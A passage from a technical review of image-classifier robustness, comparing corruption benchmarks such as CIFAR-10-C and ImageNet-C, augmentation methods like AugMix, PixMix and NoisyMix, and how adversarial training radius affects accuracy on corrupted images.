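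Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6. It was highest for impulse noise, at 0.90. Solarize, one of the nine transformations, puts bright pixels into a picture, as impulse noise does. The correlation was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35), so resemblance, at least as they measured it, does not explain every result.

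A further experiment makes it less likely that this correlation has another cause, such as larger combinations training better networks. The group drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, a method that blends several altered copies of each picture, and ranked them by distance from the test corruptions. Training on only about the 100 closest worked better than ordinary training on AugMix images, though the gain from using close transformations was never much more than one point. Training on the most distant ones made results about five points worse.

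### Corruptions unlike those in the benchmark

If resemblance explains part of a high score, the score should fall on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built such a test for CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10-C̄ (the bar distinguishes it from CIFAR-10-C), and another for ImageNet. They wrote 30 new corruptions and sampled 100,000 candidate sets of ten from them. A set qualified only if a baseline network made about as many errors on it as on the original benchmark. They measured each set's distance from the original corruptions and kept the ten types that contributed most to that distance:

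- blue and brown noise, which have more fine or more coarse variation than ordinary noise;
- a checkerboard, lines, sparkles and inverse sparkles, which cover parts of the picture;
- circular motion blur, ripples, and a pinch and twirl;
- chromatic aberration, which separates the colours.

The procedure was fixed before any training method was tested on the new corruptions, so no corruption type was chosen for being hard for a particular method.

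The table gives average errors over ten training runs of a Wide ResNet. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of each training image.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-10-C̄ | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.0% | 27.1% | |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 33% |

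All three methods do worse on the new corruptions, and AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian swap ranks. Patch Gaussian's remaining advantage over the baseline comes entirely from blue noise, where it cuts the error from 42.9% to 9.0%. Over the other nine types it averages 25.5%, against 25.4% for the baseline, and on chromatic aberration its error is 59.5%, against 42.9%. AugMix averages 16.7% over the same nine types, still well below the baseline, so a good part of its improvement extends to unfamiliar corruptions.

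The baseline makes the same number of errors on both sets, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. On ImageNet, Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation, and their errors did not rise consistently. For example, a vision transformer's error fell from 44.5% to 41.1%, while that of a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures rose from 38.1% to 39.2%. The distance measure has flaws, however. It counts blue noise as distant from the original corruptions, although Mintun and colleagues concede that blue noise is much like impulse noise.

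Some later work, such as *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reports results on both test sets. Any noise used for training in that paper excludes the noise types that appear in either set.

### Tuning on the test corruptions

Yin and colleagues also showed that holding out a single corruption can be a weak test of robustness to unseen corruptions. For each of 13 corruption types, they trained a network on the other corruptions at the same severity and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% with standard training to 93.4%, and on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 94.5%. In both cases, the training set still included very similar corruptions. Fog has no such close match, and accuracy on it rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

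Researchers can also fit a method to the benchmark without training on any of its corruptions. If they try 20 settings and keep the one with the highest CIFAR-10-C score, that score is likely to overestimate performance on new corruptions. Mintun and colleagues compare this to ordinary machine learning, with the augmentations as the training set and the corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny, with around ten basic transformations in the first and 15 corruption types in the second. They conclude that researchers need a separate group of dissimilar corruptions for the final test.

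The four extra corruption types in CIFAR-10-C resemble the 15 main ones, so they cannot test whether a network is robust to new kinds of corruption. *BIRD* (2025), a paper on passing robustness from one network to another, nevertheless trains "teacher" networks on the main types and tests their "students" on the extra ones.

### Do the gains carry over to real photographs?

The main evidence on this point comes from ImageNet, and two large studies reached opposite conclusions. Taori and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 networks on both artificially altered and unaltered photographs. One of their tests was ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the steps behind the original test set. More accurate networks do better on both, so the group first fitted a curve β that predicts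 a standard network's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the old ones. They then defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the old test).

Effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24). For robustness to L2 and L-infinity attacks, the correlation was −0.05. No single artificial test predicted robustness on all the natural tests.

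Adversarially trained networks did show effective robustness on video, where the test was to classify the worst of several nearly identical frames. Their accuracy was higher than their clean accuracy predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on those frames than ResNet-50s with standard training, by 8.5 and 0.7 points. Adversarial training had lowered their clean accuracy so much that the prediction was easy to beat. Low clean accuracy can make relative mCE look better in a similar way.

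Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) defend the use of artificial corruptions in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and compared errors on these with errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs. The best method combined AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by running them through image-processing networks with randomly altered weights. It cut a ResNet-50's error from 65% to 45% on the artificial blurs and from 58.7% to 51.7% on the real ones, an improvement about a third as large. The same combination also lowered the error on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects from 63.9% to 53.2%.

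Data augmentation helped little when the test images came from a different country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from North American shopfronts and tested them on shopfronts in France. The standard network's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and the best augmentation method reduced it only to 55.4%.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs without deliberate damage, so learning to cope with blur should do little to improve a network's performance on it. On the renditions, Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix gave a substantial 11.2 points of effective robustness. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the real change looks like the artificial one, which fits the results on blur and on French shopfronts. The evidence for CIFAR-10-C is indirect because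 neither study tested CIFAR networks on real damage.

For image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares accuracy under artificial corruptions with accuracy on ACDC, a collection of real driving scenes in bad conditions. The correlation is 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.69 to 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels, and the paper calls the artificial corruptions a reasonable proxy. These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but they are between plain accuracies. A network that is better at segmentation in general would score higher on both tests, and effective robustness is designed to remove that effect.

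Newer benchmarks are meant to make the artificial corruptions more realistic. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) describe one for ImageNet that uses a scene's three-dimensional layout, so that fog, for example, can depend on distance. Another applies corruptions in pairs and varies their strength over time.

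## Do methods that win on corruptions resist attacks?

Training methods that greatly raise corruption accuracy do little against attacks. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) raised a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 73.6% to 90.5% by blending fractals and other patterns into its training images. Under an L-infinity attack with a quarter of the usual radius, the same network classified 17.9% of test images correctly, up from 8.7% with standard training. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy at the full radius.

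### AugMix step by step

AugMix makes varied training pictures that still look like the original. Applying many operations one after another soon makes a picture unrecognisable, so Hendrycks and colleagues apply short sequences side by side and blend the results:

1. Make three copies of the picture x. Apply one, two or three random operations to each, such as rotating, shifting, shearing or reducing the number of colour levels.
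2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and use them to blend the copies into a single picture x_aug.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and blend the result with the original: x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug.

The list of operations contains no noise and no blur, so the network first meets those in the test.

The second half of the method is a consistency loss. For each picture, the program makes two AugMix versions and runs all three through the network. Call the predicted class probabilities p₀ for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the two versions, and let M be their average. The training loss is

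L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂),

where λ sets the weight of the second term and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS = ⅓ [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ], with KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ).

JS is zero when the three predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.9 on the first altered version and 0.3 on the second. The average is 0.7, the three KL terms are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.34, and JS is their mean, 0.19. The label y appears only in the first term of the loss, so the altered pictures affect training only through their agreement with the original.

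Averaged over four architectures, AugMix cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%, and on CIFAR-100-C from 55.6% to 38.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested its parts separately on a Wide ResNet, whose error on CIFAR-10-C was 26.9% with standard training. Random sequences of operations alone reduced it to 17.0%. Adding the consistency loss gave 14.7%, adding the blending instead gave 13.1%, and adding both gave 11.2%. More blending does not always help, since adding Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, to AugMix raised the error to 13.3%.

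### Other routes to a high corruption score

DeepAugment uses randomly altered image-processing networks to change a picture's textures and colours while leaving the objects in place. In ImageNet-C tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, a version using the super-resolution network EDSR lowered mCE from 78.2 to 65.4, close to PixMix's 65.8.

PixMix uses 14,230 fractals from the art website DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are pictures optimised to excite one unit of a neural network as strongly as possible. It first applies an ordinary operation, such as a rotation, to half of the training pictures. It then mixes each picture in up to four rounds, each time adding or multiplying in a fractal, a feature visualisation or another altered copy of the same picture. PixMix keeps the label unchanged and uses no consistency loss.

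NoisyMix combines several of these ideas. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, start from a method that Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, had introduced. It blends two training pictures x and x′ into λx + (1 − λ)x′, where λ is now a random mixing weight, blends their labels in the same proportion, and adds noise:

noisy blend = (1 + σ₁ξ₁) ⊙ (λx + (1 − λ)x′) + σ₂ξ₂.

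Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ contain one random number for each value in the image, σ₁ and σ₂ set the noise strength, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. NoisyMix can apply the same noisy blending to hidden-layer activations. It then adds a Jensen-Shannon term that compares the predictions for this blend with those for a blend of the AugMix versions of x and x′. On CIFAR-100-C, a Wide ResNet scored 47.4% with standard training, 58.7% with noisy blending alone, 64.0% with AugMix-style images alone and 71.9% with the full method.

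Earlier studies had found that pruning, the removal of most of a network's weights, makes it more fragile under corruptions. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) found that the effect depends on how the network is pruned. Corruption accuracy fell when they trained a network once, pruned it and briefly retrained it. But accuracy rose slightly when they removed some weights, restarted the full training schedule and repeated the cycle. A wide network trained on AugMix pictures reached 91.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with only 4% of its weights.

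They then combined six pruned networks into an ensemble, three trained on images augmented with AugMix and three on images with Gaussian noise. For each batch of 100 test images, a selection step measures the amount of fine and coarse detail to determine which training set the batch resembles more, then uses only the three networks trained on that set. This ensemble reached 92.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 71.3% on CIFAR-100-C.

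### The scores

RobustBench also ranks models by corruption accuracy. These are some of its CIFAR-10-C entries as of August 2025:

| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned ensemble | WideResNet-18-2 | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| NoisyMix | WideResNet-28-4 | 96.73% | 92.78% |
| Single pruned network with AugMix | WideResNet-18-2 | 96.66% | 90.94% |
| AugMix | ResNeXt-29 | 95.83% | 89.09% |
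| Gaussian noise | PreActResNet-18 | 93.24% | 85.04% |
| Standard training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 73.46% |

Like DeepAugment, the third-ranked entry (92.17%) uses pre-trained image-processing networks, but it chooses the distortions adversarially. The list also includes networks trained for L2 or L-infinity robustness, the best of which scores 88.23%. The newest of the 23 entries dates from 2022, so the list doesn't cover later results.

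The two leaders have an advantage on the noise corruptions. Half of the pruned ensemble was trained on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same strength as severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, and NoisyMix also adds Gaussian noise. RobustBench notes this overlap for the network in the Gaussian noise row, but not for the two leaders. When Erichson and colleagues exclude the noise corruptions from the ImageNet-C average, NoisyMix's lead over AugMix shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.9.

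The entries also differ in architecture, so the gaps between them don't isolate the effect of the training method. Erichson and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 with each method, five times each:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3% | 73.8% | 77.7% | 48.4% |
| Mixup | 95.8% | 80.4% | 79.7% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 95.5% | 88.8% | 77.0% | 64.6% |
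| NoisyMix | 95.3% | 91.2% | 79.7% | 71.0% |

On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix gains 16 points and NoisyMix almost 23, and neither loses more than a point of clean accuracy. These gains therefore come from better corruption robustness, not from a more accurate network.

### What the training leaves open inside a norm ball

An attack succeeds if it finds one point within the radius that the network misclassifies. The AugMix loss is an average over random draws, so even severe errors in a small region that the draws rarely reach add almost nothing to it.

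A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. Let g(x) be the network's margin on picture x, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is right when g is positive. For a small change δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + w·δ,

where w is the gradient of the margin, a list of 3,072 numbers. Among all changes with an L2 norm of at most ε, the worst one lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. Among those with an L-infinity norm of at most ε, the worst lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w. To resist attacks, a network needs these quantities to be small compared with its margin.

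AugMix's consistency loss instead penalises differences between the predictions for x and an altered copy a(x), which in this approximation means keeping w·(a(x) − x) small. The gradient can be large and still meet this condition if it is at right angles to the changes that rotations, shifts and recolouring make. An attacker can change the image in any direction in the 3,072-dimensional input space, including directions that this loss doesn't constrain.

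Most AugMix pictures also lie well outside the ball. The elastic transform at severity 1, which mostly shifts a picture by up to two or three pixels, changes it by about 7 in L2 norm. If x_aug is that far from the original, blending the two with a uniformly random weight m gives a picture within 0.5 of the original only about 7% of the time.

AugMax, a later variant of AugMix, trains on the worst mixture of operations instead of a random one. Erichson and colleagues list it at 90.36% on CIFAR-10-C, against 88.8% for AugMix. But training on the worst mixture of rotations and recolourings is not the same as training on the worst pixel changes. Pruning removes weights without limiting the gradient.

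NoisyMix is the only one of these methods with a theorem about attacks. Erichson and colleagues prove that, up to small correction terms,

NoisyMix loss ≥ average over i of [ max over ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ εᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ] + a stability term.

The expression in square brackets is the L2 adversarial loss on training image i, so lowering the NoisyMix loss also tends to lower an upper bound on that adversarial loss. The result applies to two-class problems, small amounts of noise and mixing, and networks that already classify their training images correctly. The radii εᵢ are positive and vary between images, but the theorem does not guarantee that any of them is close to 0.5. It gives a reason to expect some L2 robustness on training images, but does not show whether the amount would matter in a standard test.

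### Accuracy under attack

Hendrycks and colleagues attacked the networks in their PixMix study with 20 steps of PGD at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. All the networks were Wide ResNets of the same size. They trained AugMix without its consistency loss, because that loss needs at least three times the memory. The table converts their error rates to accuracies:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 under attack | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100 under attack |
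|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.6% | 8.7% | 50.0% | 3.2% |
| Cutout | 74.1% | 4.0% | 48.5% | 1.5% |
| Mixup | 79.0% | 6.7% | 52.0% | 2.6% |
| AutoAugment | 77.8% | 4.9% | 53.0% | 1.9% |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 87.6% | 13.2% | 64.6% | 4.4% |
| PixMix | 90.5% | 17.9% | 69.5% | 7.1% |

The attack column also gives an upper bound on the same networks' accuracy at the two usual radii, 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. If PGD can make a network misclassify an image with a change of at most 2/255, that change is also allowed at 8/255. It is within the L2 limit too, because its L2 norm is at most 2/255 × √3072, or about 0.43. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at either usual radius is therefore at most 17.9% for PixMix and 13.2% for this version of AugMix. The true figures are probably much lower, since the usual L-infinity radius is four times as large as the one tested and stronger attacks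 than PGD exist. On ImageNet, the 2/255 attack already reduced every method's accuracy to zero.

The bound does not cover AugMix with its consistency loss. That loss penalises changes in the network's predictions, so it could plausibly improve adversarial robustness a little.

AugMix and PixMix improve both scores, so they show weak transfer and no trade-off. AutoAugment and Mixup show a small trade-off. On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment gains 4.2 points on corruptions and loses 3.8 under attack, while Mixup gains 5.4 and loses 2.0. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, but the losses are only 1.3 and 0.6 points. Hendrycks and colleagues give one figure per method and don't report variation between training runs, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

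PixMix's small gain under attack seems to come from the feature visualisations. On CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues varied the pictures that PixMix blends in:

| Pictures blended in | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only altered copies of the training picture | 65.9% | 3.3% |
| Fractals | 67.7% | 4.5% |
| Feature visualisations from other networks | 69.7% | 8.5% |
| Feature visualisations from the network in training | 68.6% | 9.4% |

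A feature visualisation is a pattern that a network responds to strongly, found by following the network's gradients. An attack also follows gradients, but it starts from a particular picture and aims to cause an error. Accuracy under attack rises as the patterns depend more closely on the network in training, as expected if robustness to attacks comes from training on the network's own weak points. This evidence is only suggestive, because the last increase in accuracy under attack, from 8.5% to 9.4%, is small. Corruption accuracy doesn't follow the same order.

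### The pruned model against unfamiliar attacks

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, compared one of the pruned models of Diffenderfer and colleagues with adversarially trained networks. They conclude that the pruned model has high corruption robustness "but no adversarial robustness". Their evidence is a set of six attacks that none of the networks had trained against:

| Test | Pruned model | L-infinity-trained network |
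|---|---|---|
| Common corruptions | 91.1% | 73.4% |
| L0 attack | 74.1% | 55.5% |
| Fog attack | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Gabor attack | 76.5% | 53.8% |
| Snow attack | 18.3% | 32.9% |
| Elastic attack | 12.6% | 56.6% |
| JPEG attack | 0.0% | 33.4% |
| All six attacks | 0.0% | 19.1% |

These attacks all differ from plain L2 and L-infinity attacks on the pixels. The L0 attack can change a few pixels by any amount. In the fog, snow and elastic attacks, the attacker chooses the pattern of fog, snow or distortion to fool the network, whereas CIFAR-10-C draws it at random. The Gabor attack does the same with striped noise. The JPEG attack changes the numbers a JPEG file would store for the picture, within an L-infinity limit on those numbers.

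In the last row, a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all six attacks, so the score can't be higher than the lowest of the six. The pruned model's 0.0% therefore comes from the JPEG attack alone. Without that attack, its score could be anything up to 12.6%. On the L0, fog and Gabor attacks, it beats the L-infinity-trained network by 19 to 30 points, and its average over all six is only slightly lower (42.7% against 46.2%). "No adversarial robustness" is too strong a description of these results, because the pruned model resists some attacks well, though it hardly resists others at all.

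The snow and elastic results are more informative than the 0.0% because CIFAR-10-C includes both kinds of corruption. The pruned model averages 91.1% across the benchmark's corruptions, but its accuracy drops below 20% when an attacker chooses the snow or the elastic distortion. So even for a kind of corruption in the benchmark, high accuracy on random examples does not guarantee high accuracy on the worst one. Accuracy is much higher under the fog attack, at 74.5%, though that may depend on how much the attacker is allowed to change. The comparison doesn't include a network with standard training, so we can't tell how much of the 74.5% comes from pruning and AugMix, and how much any accurate network would achieve.

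### Adapting to the test images

The selection step in the pruned ensemble looks at the test images before choosing which networks to use. A simpler kind of adaptation works inside a single network. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature h to

(h − μ) / s,

where μ and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation. Normally the network stores both numbers during training and reuses them ever after. Corruption shifts the features, and the stored numbers no longer fit. The remedy is to recompute μ and s from a batch of test images, which requires no labels and no change to the weights.

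Contrast reduction shows why this can work. At severity 5, it shrinks all differences between pixels to 15%. A feature that measures the difference between neighbouring pixels shrinks by the same factor, and dividing by the stored s leaves it at 15% of its usual strength. The standard deviation over a batch of such images also shrinks to 15%, so dividing by the recomputed s restores the feature to its normal size. This relies on the images in the batch having similar damage. If half of them were clean, the recomputed statistics would fit neither half.

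Recomputing the statistics doesn't protect against an attack on one picture. The attack shifts that picture's features in a direction that hurts its classification, but it hardly changes an average over 100 pictures, so the new μ and s don't correct the shift.

Recomputing the statistics also creates a new vulnerability, because the prediction for one picture then depends on the other pictures in the batch as well. Someone who can submit a few pictures to the same batch could design them to shift μ and s, causing errors on other people's pictures without altering them. The selection step in the pruned ensemble has a similar weakness in principle, since added pictures could make it choose the wrong networks. Some adaptive methods also update the network's weights during the test, in which case the harm could carry over to later batches. Neither CIFAR-10-C nor a standard norm-bounded attack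 would detect this, because neither includes pictures designed to disrupt the predictions for others.

### A partial exception: Gaussian noise

Training on Gaussian noise gives a clearer gain against norm-bounded attacks. Ford and colleagues added noise to each training picture, with a strength drawn at random between zero and a fixed maximum, and attacked the resulting networks with 100 steps of PGD. They found that noise training "moderately improves adversarial robustness", though less than adversarial training does. They also used PGD to estimate the L2 distance from each test picture to the nearest error. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with a maximum noise strength of 0.4, the average distance was larger than with standard training.

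The approximation used above for AugMix suggests why noise differs from rotations and recolouring. If δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then w·δ has standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. A network with a large gradient makes errors on noisy pictures whichever way the gradient points, so training on noise reduces ‖w‖₂ relative to the margin, and that ratio determines how much an L2 attack can do. An L-infinity attack depends instead on ‖w‖₁, which can be up to √3072, or about 55, times as large as ‖w‖₂, so training on noise limits L-infinity attacks less tightly.

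Accuracy on corruptions depends on how much noise is used in training. On their own set of 15 corruption types, Ford and colleagues measured 76.3% accuracy for standard training and 81.2% for noise training with a maximum of 0.1. With a maximum of 0.4, accuracy was 74.7%, slightly below standard training, even though they showed that this network was farther from its nearest errors. The stronger noise raised accuracy on shot noise from 59.3% to 84.6% but lowered it on severity-5 contrast reduction from 85.7% to 18.0%.

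## Do adversarially trained models cope with corruptions?

Adversarial training can raise accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by almost nine points, but it works best with a perturbation radius only a fifth of the usual L2 radius, or an eighth of the usual L-infinity radius. At the usual radii, published results range from a slight loss to a large gain in accuracy. Most early studies tested only networks that other groups had adversarially trained, and they reached opposite conclusions.

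### An early disagreement

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence against L-infinity attacks. The method trains a network to give a picture and its attacked copy similar logits, which are the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The test used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and measured how often the predicted class changed while a picture changed slightly over about 30 frames. Fine-tuning with logit pairing made the predicted class change 41% less often.

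This was surprising because other researchers had already broken the defence. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* notes that logit pairing turned out not to increase adversarial robustness. Training on attacked images can therefore make a network's predictions steadier even when it fails to protect the network against attacks. However, steady predictions can still be inaccurate, as when a classifier gives every frame the same wrong label.

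Ford and colleagues measured the accuracy of the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, using their own selection of 15 corruption types from CIFAR-10-C. It scored 80.9%, against 76.3% for standard training. It improved most on frosted-glass blur (from 51.1% to 80.2%) and shot noise (from 59.3% to 82.8%), but did worse on fog and contrast. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence against attacks also report results on corruptions.

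They also found an exception on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where adversarial training lowered accuracy under strong Gaussian noise from 96.9% to 78.2%, and under noise that blackens random pixels from 81.4% to 27.5%. The digits are nearly pure black and white, so a network can resist small L-infinity changes by rounding each pixel to one or the other. Rounding works less well against strong noise, which often changes a pixel enough that it rounds to the wrong color.

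On ImageNet, the results were negative. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* tested two adversarially trained networks that other groups had released:

| Network | Training | ImageNet-C accuracy | Without the noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| ResNet-152 | Standard | 45.0% | 47.9% |
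| ResNet-152 | Adversarial | 35.0% | 35.9% |

The paper also tested an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, where a single change has to work on every picture. Its accuracy rose from 21.1% to 22.2%, but with the noise corruptions excluded, it fell from 23.9% to 23.1%.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 10.1 points lower than the standard network on corrupted photographs, but it also scored 15.6 points lower on clean ones, at 60.5% against 76.1%. Corruption reduced its accuracy by 31.4 points, compared with 36.9 for the standard network. The experiment can't show whether adversarial training harms corruption robustness itself or whether the adversarially trained networks had become worse at recognising photographs in general.

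### Varying the radius

Kireev and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had used publicly available robust models without adjusting the radius. Those models came from research on attacks, and nothing suggests that the radius used there is best for fog or blur. So the team trained its own networks over a range of radii.

They used a ResNet-18 and trained it for 150 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. The only augmentations were flips and crops, to keep anything resembling the test corruptions out of training. Every training image was an attacked one. For small radii, they replaced the repeated steps of PGD with a single step of full length,

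δ = ε · g,

where g is the same direction as in PGD. This made training cheap, at 1.3 hours on one graphics card compared with 0.8 for standard training. With a large radius, a network may learn to resist only the single-step attack and remain open to attacks with several steps, so at 8/255 and 10/255 they used ten steps of PGD.

In the L-infinity experiments, standard training gave a corruption accuracy of 74.5% (74.6% in the paper's tables). Adversarial training with a radius of 1/255 raised it to 82.7%, while a radius of 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%. Someone who tested only 8/255, the usual radius, would conclude that adversarial training has no effect on corruption accuracy or slightly reduces it.

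The L2 results are available for each corruption type. Radius 0 stands for standard training:

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 58.7% | 66.4% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
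| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| All 15 types | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Average accuracy across corruptions is highest at an adversarial training radius of 0.1, and radii from 0.08 to 0.2 come within about half a point of it. Even a radius of 0.01 raises accuracy on Gaussian noise by 12.5 points, although the noise at severity 5 changes an image by more than 500 times that radius. The best radius varies by corruption. It is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, while accuracy on brightness is highest without adversarial training.

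The benefit also grows with corruption severity. At radius 0.1, the gain over standard training is 3.5 points at severity 1 and 13.9 points at severity 5.

Kireev and colleagues chose the best radius by its score on the 15 test corruptions, which could make the result look better than it is. When they chose using only the four extra corruption types, they got the same radii on CIFAR-10. This check is not fully independent because the extra types resemble the main ones, but with only seven L-infinity radii and eight L2 radii to choose from, there was little room for overfitting.

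Whether these results show a trade-off depends on the starting point. Going from standard training to L2 training at radius 0.5 improves both corruption accuracy, by 4.8 points, and adversarial robustness. Going from 0.1 to 0.5, the usual radius in work on attacks, lowers corruption accuracy by 4.0 points. Kireev and colleagues found the network trained at 0.1 substantially more robust than the standard network to L2 attacks at radii from 0.05 to 0.5, though they used only one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

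### Lost clean accuracy

Kireev and colleagues' explanation is that a larger radius lowers clean accuracy, and corruption accuracy falls with it. The figures at the best radii fit this. Standard training has 95.1% clean accuracy and loses 20.5 points on corrupted images. The L2 network at radius 0.1 has 93.6% clean accuracy, 1.5 points lower, but loses about half as much to corruption (10.2 points).

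At larger radii, brightness can stand in for clean accuracy, because it is the mildest of the 15 types for most networks. Between radius 0.1 and radius 1, accuracy on brightened images falls by 13.0 points and the average over all types by 9.7. The decline in corruption accuracy is no larger than one would expect from a network that has become worse at recognising objects in general. (It is very uneven, however: at radius 1 the network is still about four points ahead of standard training on the 13 types other than fog and contrast.)

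Regaining clean accuracy doesn't always help much with corruptions. Xie and colleagues' AdvProp trains on both clean and attacked images, with separate batch-normalisation layers for each, and uses only the layers for clean images at test time. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, it reached 94.7% clean accuracy, 1.4 points above ordinary L-infinity training, but its 82.9% accuracy on corruptions was only 0.2 points higher. It did better on brightness and fog and worse on noise. Mixing clean and attacked images without separate layers brought no benefit.

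The same approach helped much less on full-size photographs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best L-infinity radius raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 47.7%, and the best L2 radius raised it to 48.4%. Clean accuracy barely changed. Choosing the radius carefully therefore avoids the ten-point losses seen on ImageNet-C, but it doesn't produce a gain like the one on CIFAR-10-C. The small gain comes from severe corruptions, with the L2 network 2.5 points ahead of standard training at severity 5 but 0.8 points behind at severity 1.

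### Large networks and extra data

If lost clean accuracy limits corruption accuracy in models trained at the usual radii, then anything that restores clean accuracy should also restore corruption accuracy. The adversarially trained networks on RobustBench provide a test. Six of them share one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which is much larger than a ResNet-18. Four come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) and two from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). "Extra data" means images from outside the CIFAR-10 training set.

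| Training | Extra data | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 (2020) | No | 85.29% | 76.37% | 8.9 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 (2020) | Yes | 91.10% | 81.84% | 9.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 (2021) | Yes | 92.23% | 82.82% | 9.4 |
| L2, 0.5 (2020) | No | 90.90% | 84.90% | 6.0 |
| L2, 0.5 (2020) | Yes | 94.74% | 87.68% | 7.1 |
| L2, 0.5 (2021) | Yes | 95.74% | 88.23% | 7.5 |
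| Standard (WideResNet-28-10) | No | 94.78% | 73.46% | 21.3 |

The last column hardly changes within each norm. For the 2020 networks with L-infinity training, extra data adds 5.8 points of clean accuracy and 5.5 points of corruption accuracy. With L2 training, it adds 3.8 and 2.8 points. Extra data makes these networks better at recognising objects, and most of that improvement carries over to corrupted images, but it does not make the networks less sensitive to corruption. This supports Kireev and colleagues' explanation with evidence independent of their experiments.

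The best of these networks beats the standard network by 1.0 point on clean images and 14.8 on corrupted ones, even though it was trained against L2 attacks of the usual size. Adversarial training can't be credited with all 14.8 points, because the standard network is smaller and had no extra data. The list has no WideResNet-70-16 with standard training, with or without extra images, to compare it with.

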